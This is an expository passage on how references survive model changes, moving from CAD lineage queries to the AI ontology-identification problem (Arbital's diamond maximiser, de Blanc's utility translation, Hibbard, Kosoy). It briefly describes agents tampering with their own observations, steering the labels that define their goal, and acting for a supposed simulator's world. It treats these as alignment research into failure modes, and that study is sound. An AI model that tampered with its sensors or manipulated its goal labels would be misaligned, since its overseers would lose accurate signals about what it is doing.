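Cascaval and colleagues tested the language on 23 designs, from overlapping polygons to complete solid parts. The median design had 10 operations, 3 queries, 4 faces and 37 line segments or arcs, and the most complex ones reached 62 operations, 10 queries and 206 faces. They note that over 95% of the designs in DeepCAD have at most 40 operations. This suggests that the test designs are realistic in length, but it doesn't show that their references are realistic, because DeepCAD's designs lack such references.

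The paper reports that queries take less than 20% of the time needed for geometry. This is true of its six benchmark programs taken together, which spent 2.98 milliseconds on queries and 15.00 on geometry. For individual programs, the figure ranges from 10% to 37%, but none spent even one millisecond on queries, so speed isn't a serious obstacle. It is less clear how easily designers can write the queries. The paper mentions a small user study on this but doesn't report its results.

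The proof doesn't cover general splines, which can cross any number of times, but the designer can assert that two splines cross only once. The language combines shapes only as flat outlines, before turning them into solids. Cascaval and colleagues expect the same principles to work for solids, with faces in place of edges, but they didn't implement this.

The larger limit is that the designer has to foresee what can happen to the shape. The proof guarantees that a suitable query exists, but the designer still has to write it. If the designer never considers that B might be wider than A, from(B.bottom) will produce two grooves without any warning, which is again a spurious reference, now caused by the designer's own rule.

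Nobody can check every shape, because their number grows combinatorially. A cautious designer will write queries for the changes they anticipate and add assertions that stop the program in most other cases. Some questions will still come up only when something fails, but the designer won't have to answer the same one twice.

### Getting a query from a click

Most CAD users select things by clicking and may not want to write queries. Mathur and colleagues built a program that turns a click in FreeCAD into a query for CadQuery, a programming library for CAD. CadQuery's conditions are mostly geometric, such as "circular", "highest" or "parallel to this axis". The program repeatedly adds the condition that best separates the clicked elements from the rest, until only the clicked elements match. For example, if the user makes a bottle from two stacked cylinders and clicks the edges at the neck,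 the query is "circular, and neither highest nor lowest".

Mathur and colleagues tried this on 22 of CadQuery's own example designs, which contain 55 queries. The program reproduced 43 of them exactly, and 4 others were logically equivalent. The remaining 8 gave the same shapes in 50 random variations of the dimensions. In a study with six users, 98% of the queries were correct when users could click and 85% when they had to write everything by hand. Clicking went wrong only twice, when one user gave up on selecting many edges and another clicked the wrong element in a symmetric design.

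These results are encouraging for simple selections, since the generated queries had fewer than two conditions on average. But for a selection on a propeller with no modelling history, the program needed 106 conditions. A query that long almost describes the present shape, and would probably stop working if the shape were edited much. Conditions such as "highest" also lack smoothness, because a different face can become the highest without any topology change.

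UW PLSE proposes using clicks in several versions of a design to work out the selection rule, much as Excel's FlashFill works out a formula from a few cells the user has filled in. In the example of the two squares, a click on the 2 cm edge fits both from(B.bottom) and derivedFrom(B.bottom). If the user then moves B down until the squares are flush and clicks the merged edge, only derivedFrom still fits.

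The post leaves open how to rank the queries that fit, and how users who can't read a query could check it. FlashFill shows its answer for every remaining cell, but a design with continuously variable dimensions has infinitely many shapes, so a program can't show them all. It might help to show users only the shapes on which the fitting queries disagree, though the program would first have to find those shapes.

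Recent AI systems have the language model write the query. In *LLM4CAD-Editor* (2026), a model can identify an edge by the sketch corner that traced it out during an extrusion. The paper found that this made editing more reliable than with CadQuery. *CADDesigner* lets an AI agent select by lineage, geometry or both. In Liu and colleagues' system, the agent can state how many elements it expects to find, and it gets an error if the number is wrong. This is the same safeguard as "single", and it lets the agent correct the query before continuing.

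### What every operation has to declare

A lineage query works only if every operation has rules that link its outputs to the inputs they come from. Anyone who adds an operation to the language of Cascaval and colleagues has to write these rules for it. If the operation creates new elements, the rules must link each one to a set of inputs that identifies it uniquely, and that set must not include any input that could change without affecting the element.

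In return, the program doesn't need to keep the old shape, and only the designer's program has to persist. Kripac's method compares the old history with the new one, whereas this program records the lineage again on each run and applies the queries only to that record.

Sometimes there is no lineage to query. In *B-rep Matching for Collaborating Across CAD Systems*, Jones, Noeckel and colleagues describe a team that designs an engine around a cylinder imported from another team's CAD system. When the other team changes the cylinder, the engine team imports a new boundary representation. It doesn't record which new faces came from which old ones, so the program has to match them.

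Changing the kinds of elements causes a deeper problem. The queries select points, edges, polygons and faces. If a new version of the program built shapes out of tiny cubes instead, there would be no edges to select, and no operation would have declared which cubes came from B's bottom side. A programmer could write that declaration, but only after learning the new representation.

The owner of a gardening robot could write a similar rule in advance, telling the robot to trim all the plants if the hedge turns out to be several, and to stop if two rows fit the description. The rule would cover the changes the owner foresaw, provided the robot's learning process recorded which new items came from which old ones. It wouldn't cover a new model made of things the owner couldn't have described when writing the rule.

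## A goal to make diamonds, after the discovery of nuclear physics

A scientific discovery can change a model in ways nobody could have written a rule for beforehand. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, examines what this means for an agent with a very simple goal: to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The page measures diamond by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound (joined by shared electrons) to four other carbon atoms. The goal avoids disputes about human values, so any remaining difficulty comes from making the goal refer to carbon.

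Suppose the agent's model is a list of atoms, each with a number for its type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function is then

U = the number of type-6 atoms bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

A carbon atom inside a diamond counts because it has four carbon neighbours, whereas one in graphite has only three. The definition also wrongly counts the central atom of neopentane, a gas whose molecules contain five carbon atoms. But the agent would still make diamond, because diamond scores almost one point per carbon atom and neopentane scores only one point for every five.

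The programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, which Arbital calls the problem of unknown substrate. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but physicists may find something beneath quarks. Even if the programmers know exactly what diamond is, they may not know where the agent's model represents it, which is the problem of unknown representation.

AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, has the representation problem in an extreme form. It considers every program that could predict its observations from its actions. The programmers know that each program's output is a prediction of a webcam signal, but they have no general way to find a representation of diamonds inside the program. In one of Arbital's examples, a program predicts well by simulating a whole universe in which an advanced civilisation works out the predictions. To count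 real diamonds, the utility function would have to find that civilisation, decode its thoughts and rely on it having already counted them.

According to Arbital, the representation problem is likely to appear first in practice, because an agent will probably find a more efficient way to store information about diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

### An agent that can only believe in atoms

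Arbital's main thought experiment gives its agent, AIXI-atomic, a fixed ontology. The agent considers only universes made of atoms that obey the physics of about 1900. All its hypotheses have the same format, so the programmers can apply U to any of them. The thought experiment also supposes that the programmers have patched the old physics to fit everything they have observed so far and have given the agent a rule for converting simulated light into webcam signals.

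The agent then sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe directly, but atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that fits the results is therefore a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates a quantum world and sends its output to the webcam. The agent tries to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Under this hypothesis, a diamond in front of the webcam is only a pattern in the computer's memory, so it adds nothing to the agent's score. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do next.

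Letting the agent believe in nuclear physics wouldn't help if the programmers left the utility function unchanged. Suppose U gives the same value, c, to every outcome in a nuclear universe, because it finds no basic carbon atoms there. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = (sum over atomic hypotheses h of P(h) × U(h, a)) + c × P(nuclear).

The last term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a nuclear universe, where it could build a factory to make a billion tonnes of diamond. Building the factory would add nothing to the agent's expected score, but an action that would add one diamond atom in the unlikely universe of the giant computer would add a millionth of a point, so the agent prefers that action. As Arbital observes, an agent that believes only in atomic universes and an agent that cares only about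 them behave identically.

Unlike the gardening robot that lost item 4, AIXI-atomic can't report an error, because every hypothesis it considers contains atoms, so its pointer always has a referent. The fixed ontology keeps U computable, but it gives the pointer a spurious referent when it should have none.

### Finding carbon again

Common sense suggests that the agent should identify a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and keep counting. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding. According to the page, no candidate formula for it was known, although de Blanc had already sketched a method for small models.

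In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that an agent first learn a model from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. The designers don't know the model in advance, so the utility function contains specifications, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and an algorithm matches these to structures in the learned model.

Hibbard wanted to stop agents from tampering with their own observations, like the robot with a photograph of a neat hedge in front of its camera. In one example, the environment has three variables, s, r and v, each true or false. The agent sees only s and v, and scores 1 whenever its action matches r, "the environment variable that is not observed". At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, except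 that it takes the opposite value 1% of the time.

The agent sees a repeating sequence of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track seven steps, so the agent can infer that a third variable exists. The specification then matches r. As long as the agent keeps watching, it can score 1 at every step, because r always equals what s was a step earlier. The agent could replace its observations with values it chooses, but then it could predict r with only 99% confidence at first, and less later. Hibbard shows that the agent will therefore not replace its observations.

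If nothing in the learned model fits the specification, Hibbard's agent either fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match. Hibbard also counts several matches as a failure. If a better model divided r into two unobserved variables, for example, the goal would no longer determine which one to follow. Hibbard's agent is still safer than AIXI-atomic, since it can discover that its goal has lost its referent. Continuing to search is riskier than failing, because a long enough search with a loose specification will eventually find an accidental match. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and doesn't describe one for a changed ontology.

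Arbital suggests storing a description of carbon's structure and searching for it in each new model, much as Cascaval and colleagues rerun a query after each rebuild. The search requires models in a readable form, so the agent might consider only models written in a language of objects, causes and categories, which can still be rich enough to express any computable prediction. The hope is that the best model will already contain a natural category for diamond. Later work on "natural latents" studies when two models must share such a category. But even in a readable language, the best model might simulate some other program, and the search would then find nothing useful.

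In Arbital's sample description, a carbon atom is a thing W made of six smaller things X, near six Y and six Z. Shared Xs bind it to four other Ws in a tetrahedral arrangement. This fits the carbon in a diamond if X are electrons, Y are protons and Z are neutrons. But nobody could have written it in 1900, because James Chadwick didn't discover the neutron until 1932. A programmer in 1900 could have described an atom bound tetrahedrally to four others of its own kind. That description would still be correct after the discovery of nuclei, but it also fits silicon crystals.

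The other option is to define diamond as the cause of certain observations, such as a set of pictures labelled "diamond". The pictures stay the same when the model changes, so the agent can look for their cause again in each new model, and the programmers don't have to know any nuclear physics. But every picture has many causes, including the light, the stone, the photographer and the pressure that formed the stone underground. Other evidence, such as a scratch the stone made on a piece of glass, narrows the choice. It rules out the light, which didn't cause the scratch, but it doesn't rule out the person who took the picture and ran the scratch test.

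Arbital also describes a stranger failure, called "Christiano's hack" after the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose a very capable agent believes that distant superintelligences are simulating many agents like itself, and it can't tell whether it is one of them. The most probable cause of its pictures is then a superintelligence's computer, and the superintelligence can choose what causes them. The agent would again act for a world outside a simulation, even though this time it has made no mistake about physics.

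### Whether carbon-14 counts

Even if the agent finds carbon in its new world model, its old goal doesn't specify which isotopes count. All carbon nuclei have six protons, but isotopes differ in their number of neutrons. About 99% of natural carbon is carbon-12, with six neutrons, and almost all the rest is carbon-13, with seven. Carbon-14, with eight, is radioactive and very rare. It forms the same kinds of bonds as other carbon but is heavier, and Arbital raises the question of whether a diamond maximiser should count it as carbon.

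Whether the goal accepts carbon-14 matters less, because half of any quantity of carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. In a diamond made purely of carbon-14, an atom counts only while it and its four neighbours are all still carbon. After 5,700 years this is true of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, of the atoms. An agent that plans far ahead would therefore avoid carbon-14 even if its goal accepted it. Carbon-13 is stable, so whether the goal accepts it still matters. Arbital's sample description happens to exclude both isotopes, because it requires six Zs.

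A programmer in 1869 could have identified carbon by its atomic weight or by its chemical behaviour, with no reason to think that the choice mattered. *Notes to Philosophy of Chemistry*, by Weisberg, Needham and Hendry, quotes Dmitri Mendeleev, who published his periodic table that year, as writing that the atomic weight belongs to carbon and not to coal or diamond. After the discovery of isotopes, a search for atoms of weight 12 finds only carbon-12, while a search by chemical behaviour finds all three natural isotopes. The programmer's choice of pointer would therefore have determined which isotopes counted as carbon, before anyone knew that isotopes existed.

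In the 1910s, chemists had to decide whether isotopes were separate elements, as some of them believed. Friedrich Paneth argued against this with two samples of lead, one with an atomic weight of 207.2 and the other 206.0. An equal mixture has an average weight of 206.6, so if atomic weight defined an element, mixing the samples would create a new one. Chemists came to define an element by its number of protons, which suited their work, but a diamond goal may have a different purpose. A jeweller has little reason to care about isotopes, while makers of some quantum sensors want diamond with almost no carbon-13.

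Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where "person" concerns how much we should care about it. People who have encountered only humans and rocks don't need an exact boundary for "person". If they then learn that minds are made of parts, they have to decide how to value a mind with only some of those parts. They could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still disagree about whether it is a person.

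### What Newton's followers meant by "mass"

Philosophers of science have studied similar splits in ordinary scientific words. Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) is about the Newtonian word "mass", Lewis's example of a word with two equally good candidates. In relativity, rest mass is the same at every speed, while relativistic mass grows as the object moves faster:

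relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so an object with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. For an airliner, the difference is less than one part in a trillion.

As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Field's view, the Newtonian word partially referred to both quantities and determinately referred to neither. *Two Conceptions of Truth?* (McGee 2005) describes a related approach, in which speakers' usage selects a family of acceptable interpretations instead of a single one. A statement is then definitely true if it is true under all of them, definitely false if false under all of them, and indefinite otherwise.

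| Newtonian statement | With rest mass | With relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This 2 kg ball, lying still, has more mass than that 1 kg ball, also lying still. | True | True | Definitely true |
| Momentum is mass times velocity. | False | True | Indefinite |
| An object's mass doesn't change with its speed. | True | False | Indefinite |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and an object's mass doesn't change with its speed. | False | False | Definitely false |

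In the last row, both parts are indefinite but the whole is definitely false, because "mass" has to mean the same thing in both. An interpreter therefore can't choose the most convenient reading of a word separately for each sentence.

In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field applies the idea to the phrase "heavier than" before Newton, when nobody distinguished mass from weight. A 3 kg rock on the moon has more mass than a 1 kg brick on Earth but weighs only half as much. According to Field, there is no fact about whether the rock is heavier in the old sense. A 12 kg rock on the moon is definitely heavier than the brick, because it has more mass and more weight. Field adds that later physicists may find distinctions we miss, so some of our own words may already be indefinite.

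A new theory doesn't always split a term, though. McGee points out that conflicting measurements of mass could have been errors in measuring one quantity. Einstein showed that there were two quantities by building a theory in which each had a useful role. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, argues that whether a word keeps its referent depends on what else it could refer to. If a bag of 5 g coins weighs 51 g, we infer that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, a term can keep its referent through a large change of theory if the closest alternative referents are very different.

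By this test, "carbon" is secure as the name of an element, since no element lies between carbon, with six protons, and nitrogen, with seven. It is less secure once the agent distinguishes isotopes. After a rebuild, an agent could check how secure a term is by looking for close rivals to the best match, much as CADIR requires the best edge to beat the runner-up by a set margin.

### Acting on a goal that has split

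The same method can show which of an agent's preferences remain after a split. Suppose the agent has a million atoms of natural carbon as graphite and can remove the carbon-13 before making diamond. The table gives the resulting values of U, ignoring atoms on the diamond's surface.

| Action | Every isotope counts | Only carbon-12 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the graphite alone | 0 | 0 |
| Make diamond from all of it | 1,000,000 | about 946,000 |
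| Remove the carbon-13, then make diamond | 989,000 | 989,000 |

The figure of 946,000 is a million times 0.989⁵, because an atom and its four neighbours must all be carbon-12. Either kind of diamond ranks above graphite under both readings, so the agent can decide to make diamond. But the readings differ on whether it should remove the carbon-13, so its goal doesn't determine which kind to make.

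If Field is right, there may be no hidden fact about which reading is correct, and then no evidence could justify giving the readings particular probabilities. This is a problem for an agent that maximises its average score across the readings, because its choice depends on those probabilities. With equal probabilities, using all the carbon scores 973,000 and removing the carbon-13 scores 989,000. Removing the carbon-13 remains better until the first reading has a probability of about 80%. There is, however, a fact about what the owner would say if asked, so an agent can reasonably be uncertain about that. Arbital also recommends asking the programmers instead of averaging over the matches, especially when the readings call for different strategies.

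Keeping only definite preferences works best for an agent with modest aims. A maximiser will soon compare options that are good on every reading, and small disagreements between the readings will then decide its choice. It may also create situations in which the readings differ more. Suppose a Newtonian engineer tells an agent to increase the mass of a ball. Adding material increases both rest mass and relativistic mass. Accelerating the ball increases only relativistic mass, but without limit if the agent has enough energy. Speakers who had never seen anything move close to the speed of light had no reason to exclude this.

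In *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, Rivat proposes judging a term by whether its referent can be specified within the range where its theory is accurate. We could then accept "carbon" within chemistry even though the old atomic theory fails elsewhere. Under a goal with the same limit, the agent would make diamond by chemical means and would not create new isotopes in a reactor. This wouldn't settle whether to remove the carbon-13 already in the graphite, but it would prevent the agent from creating many other doubtful cases.

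### When nothing in the new model fits

Sometimes the referent was never there. Suppose a woman tends her family's graves, helps distant cousins and refuses to sell the family's land, all to please her ancestors, who she believes are watching. She then comes to believe that the dead have no experiences at all. She might

- give up everything she did for the ancestors' sake,
- value the same activities for themselves,
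- keep pleasing her ancestors in a more abstract sense, for instance by doing what they would have wanted, or
- keep most of her old values but drop those that only the belief made attractive, such as refusing to sell land that nobody uses.

These responses can require different actions, and the goal "please the ancestors" doesn't specify which to choose. A simple utility maximiser would choose none of them. Suppose it is 99% sure that there are no ancestral spirits and values all outcomes without them equally. By the calculation used for atomic universes, those outcomes can't affect its choice, so it tends the graves exactly as if it were certain the spirits existed. This gives designers a reason to specify what the agent should do when a referent is probably missing, instead of letting U return a constant.

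Another Arbital page recommends "rescuing the utility function", the principle that learning what something is made of shouldn't, by default, change how much we value it. Someone who loves a friend and then learns that people are made of atoms should still love the friend. The page suggests that people who find a universe of atoms meaningless have a form of the ontology problem, because their feelings respond to the mind's usual way of representing people and not to a description of atoms.

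The principle is convincing for the friend, because the new model still contains something that talks, remembers and cares, but it is less helpful for the ancestors, because nothing in the new model watches over the graves. Neither friends nor spirits would appear in a list of the universe's basic particles, so to tell the two cases apart, an agent has to look for larger structures that do what the old model attributed to the friend or the spirits.

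Some cases lie in between. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, argues that when a new theory replaces a successful one, the terms responsible for the old theory's success correspond, under natural conditions, to terms in the new theory, within the area where the old theory worked. Phlogiston is one of the paper's examples. When chemists thought a metal was losing phlogiston, it was combining with oxygen. A goal to make a metal "lose phlogiston" could therefore survive as a goal to oxidise it, though a goal to collect a jar of pure phlogiston would have no such replacement.

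### Whether hard-coding causes the problem

A commenter on Arbital's page, apparently Christiano, objects to the whole example. The commenter argues that realistic proposals have the agent learn from its perceptions how words correspond to an initially unknown world, rather than defining diamonds or programmers in a fixed ontology. Whatever mechanism first taught the agent what a programmer is could do so again under the new physics. More likely, the agent's beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would change along with its beliefs about physics. On this view, the problem arises only because the goal is so simple that people are tempted to define it by hand.

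Six months later, the commenter still considered this a serious objection and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently had the same response. Everyone the commenter had talked to at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that worked on the problem, had switched to a subtler justification when pressed, which the commenter hadn't seen fully explained in public. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thought the diamond example was a strange way to describe it.

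The objection seems right about AIXI-atomic, which fails because its designers never let it consider anything except atoms. Chemists who had learned the word "carbon" from coal and diamonds could still identify carbon after physicists discovered the nucleus. The Arbital page is partly consistent with the objection. It concludes that programmers shouldn't hard-code the utility function, and its causal route resembles the learning process the commenter has in mind.

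But learning what a word means doesn't make an agent pursue the thing it refers to. The programmers still have to connect the goal to the learned concept. If they connect it to a particular part of the model, retraining may change what that part represents. If they define the goal as whatever people label "diamond", the agent can try to influence the labels, which brings back de Blanc's worry about goals defined over sensor readings. The goal has to follow the agent's best account of what the labels originally referred to, which is close to what Arbital calls rebinding.

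A learned concept also reflects how people use a word, which may not be enough to settle what the owner wants. An agent using one would probably count carbon-13 as carbon, because chemists do. This is a sensible default for most owners but wrong for one who needs diamond for a quantum sensor. In the ancestors case, the agent could understand the word "spirit" perfectly, conclude correctly that there are no spirits, and still not know what to do about the graves.

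## Translating a utility function from an old model to a new one

An agent whose model has changed could try to translate its whole utility function at once, without first working out what each word in its goal refers to. De Blanc's 2011 paper gives a method for this.

An agent in an ontological crisis can't plan until it resolves the crisis, because it can't evaluate the outcomes of its actions. AIXI never has such a crisis, because it maximises a reward signal that it receives regardless of what it believes about the world. AIXI-atomic never has one either, because it can only model the world as made of atoms.

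There are two reasons to build agents that can have ontological crises. An agent with a fixed ontology isn't very powerful, and programmers can assign utilities by hand only in an ontology they understand. De Blanc therefore has programmers write the utility function for a simple ontology, O₀, and lets the agent move to a better one, O₁. In practice, the agent might consider many ontologies, and a program would translate the utility function into all of them before anyone turned the agent on.

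### Two models and a map between them

Both ontologies are finite state models. At each time step, the agent takes an action x, the world enters one of n hidden states, and the agent gets a sensor reading. The state depends on the action and the previous state, and the reading depends only on the state. Both can involve chance. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model:

- Tˣ, one for each action x. The column for a state lists the probability of each state that could come next if the agent does x.
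- A, whose column for a state lists the probability of each sensor reading in that state.

A subscript 0 or 1 shows which ontology a matrix belongs to. Both ontologies must have the same possible actions and readings, which excludes the gardening robot that got a better camera.

The translation is a matrix φ that gives, for each new state s, the probability φ(r, s) that it corresponds to the old state r. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

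U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r, s) U₀(r).

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have the same structure, φ should be an isomorphism, which pairs off their states so that all the probabilities match. If they have nearly the same structure, φ should be nearly an isomorphism. The method also needs a map from old states to new ones, which De Blanc writes as φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse.

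### Scoring a translation

With a good pair of maps, either model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. To predict what action x does in the new model, the agent can translate the new state into old states, apply T₀ˣ, and translate back. The result should be close to the output of T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predicted sensor readings should also match.

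The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution q does as a substitute for the true distribution p. It is zero if they are the same, grows as q gives less probability to what actually happens, and is infinite if q rules out something that can happen. The formula is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

For matrices, D is the sum over their columns. The method looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

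Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms, but matrices of these sizes generally can't be multiplied that way. The version here follows the paper's explanation in words.)

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In the paper's one worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U₀ is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

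De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search found several local optima, where no small change helps but a very different map might be better. The best φ from ten runs was:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
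| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, was:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, the old model predicts with certainty that moving left from old location 2 leads to old location 1. In the translated prediction, φ⁻¹ first maps old location 2 to a probability distribution over new locations 1, 2 and 3. Moving left in the new model then leads to new location 1 with probability 0.014 + 0.715 = 0.729, and φ maps new location 1 back to old location 1. The translated prediction therefore gives old location 1 a probability of 0.729 instead of 1, which adds −ln 0.729, or about 0.32, to the total score.

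The translated utility function is 1 at the new right end and 0 elsewhere, which agrees with common sense. The paper reports no counterintuitive results, but this was the only example tested. It describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. Eleven bushes with ten possible heights each already have 10¹¹ states.

Other goals in the same corridor are translated less faithfully. Suppose the four old locations were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table for φ gives the five new locations values of 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. A step to the right is now worth about twice as much near the ends as in the middle, although the original goal valued every step equally.

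### A corridor with two identical ends

The method can't choose between translations that a symmetry of the new model exchanges. Let P be the matrix that moves each new state s to π(s), where π is a rearrangement that preserves the model's dynamics and observations. This means that PT₁ˣP⁻¹ = T₁ˣ for every action x, and A₁P = A₁. Take the best φ and φ⁻¹, and replace them with φP and P⁻¹φ⁻¹. None of the four parts of the total changes:

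- The old model's dynamics: φPT₁ˣP⁻¹φ⁻¹ = φT₁ˣφ⁻¹, so the translated prediction is the same as before.
- The old model's readings: A₁P⁻¹φ⁻¹ = A₁φ⁻¹, for the same reason.
- The new model's dynamics: the translated prediction becomes P⁻¹(φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ)P. Since T₁ˣ equals P⁻¹T₁ˣP, this compares the same two matrices as before, with the rows and columns of both in a new order. Reordering doesn't change the sum.
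- The new model's readings: A₁ equals A₁P, so comparing it with A₀φP also only reorders the columns.

The rearranged maps are therefore exactly as good, but they give state s the utility U₁(π(s)) instead of U₁(s). If the two utilities differ for any state, the method leaves the goal undetermined.

The paper's corridor doesn't have this problem, because the agent can see which end it is at. Making the ends look alike wouldn't be enough to create a symmetry, since flipping the corridor would also turn "move left" into "move right". But suppose a robot can stand only at the left or right end, and the two ends look the same. Its actions are "stay" and "walk to the other end", and its goal is to stand at the right end. Its rebuilt model has the same structure, but the places are now called a and b.

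| Translation | Total divergence | Utility of a | Utility of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is left and b is right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a is right and b is left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each is half left and half right | 8 ln 2, about 5.5 | ½ | ½ |

The first two translations are both perfect by the paper's standard, and a search from a random start could reach either. If it picks the wrong one, the robot will stand at the wrong end, and the score won't reveal the mistake. The compromise in the last row scores much worse because it loses information about whether the robot has moved.

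*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests extending a goal using meta-preferences, which are preferences about how to extend it, such as for simplicity or analogy with other values. If these allow several extensions, the AI should use a conservative mix of them. Here, the robot would have to find both perfect translations first and then average the resulting utilities. This would make it indifferent between the ends, which would not help an owner who wants it at the right end.

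The robot could break the tie with information the formula leaves out. If it was standing at the right end during the rebuild, it could label its current location "right" and keep count of its walks from then on.

### What the translation leaves out

The method preserves an old state's role in predictions but doesn't account for why anyone valued that state. Suppose the owner of the robot in the four-location corridor wanted it at the right end because a socket is there, three steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, the socket is at location 4, but the translation sends the robot to location 5. De Blanc mentions standing one step from the right end as a second, slightly strained answer.

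The formula also doesn't depend on how the agent got its new model. Suppose the agent found the fifth location by discovering that old location 2 was two places. A lineage record would show that new locations 2 and 3 both came from old location 2. If the agent's goal was to stand in old location 3, new location 3 should then have a utility of 0, but φ gives it 0.496.

Another question is whether a small change in the model leads to only a small change in what the agent should do. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) calls the paper a preliminary attempt and asks when a model's answers still hold after its number of variables changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for a wide class of assumptions about how behaviour reflects goals, a reward function inferred from someone's behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can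 be as wrong as possible under another, even if the two sets are almost the same. This result doesn't apply directly to hand-written utilities, but it would affect an agent that had learned its original goal.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with first defining the problem but argues that it is several problems that need different tools. Sometimes a law connects an old category to a new one, as with heat and the motion of molecules. Sometimes one category corresponds to several different things, as pain may correspond to different physical states in humans and chimpanzees. And sometimes a goal refers to something that doesn't exist, as when someone wants to find a sister they don't have.

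A map like φ can represent the first two cases, but not the last. Each of its columns must sum to 1, so every new state must correspond to some old state. Hibbard's agent at least fails when nothing matches, whereas this method always produces a utility function. A large remaining divergence could serve as a warning, but the paper gives no threshold.

### Later criticism and alternatives

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter asks why it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions are swapped. The paper gives a rule for which distribution counts as true, but it doesn't explain why this measure is better than others. Another commenter considers the search for algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical questions.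 The paper aimed only to open the subject for others.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) avoids translation by defining rewards that apply in every ontology. The reward depends on an "instrumental state", which consists of the probabilities of everything the agent could observe after any sequence of actions. Any model that predicts observations assigns an instrumental state to each of its states, so the reward carries over to a new model. The agent needn't see the reward as it acts, but it must be possible to estimate the reward by experiment. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight may not know which metal is heavier, but it can find out by weighing one of each.

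In the corridor with identical ends, both ends have the same instrumental state, so a reward of this kind can't favour either. Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on what the agent has observed and done so far, which could favour "the end where I started". But an agent that loses this history may never be able to estimate such a reward again.

The restriction also excludes some reasonable goals. A bodyguard robot might need to sacrifice itself, but only if this saves the person it protects. If the robot observes nothing after its destruction, the instrumental state is the same whether the person lives or dies, so the reward must also be the same. A programmer who starts with a reward for one ontology still has to extend it to all the others. Kosoy sees no reason why de Blanc's method should give a valid extension, and suggests looking for the simplest one instead.

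*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses human feedback to determine the values. It assumes that a person judges an AI's behaviour by adding up the values of the behaviour's features, each weighted by how strongly the person believes it is present. If a richer model's features can be translated linearly into the person's features, in a way that fits the person's beliefs about what they observe, then the richer model can represent the person's values. Like φ, this translation runs from the richer model to the simpler one, but it only has to exist for the feedback to determine the values.

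Feedback can leave values ambiguous too. If every garden an owner rates has equal amounts of box and ivy, the ratings reveal only the combined value of the two. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the observations linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur. They also analyse a person whose features are unchanged by a symmetry, and remove the ambiguity by assuming that the person's values are unchanged by it as well. That assumption would suit an owner who doesn't care which end of the corridor the robot stands at, but not one who does.

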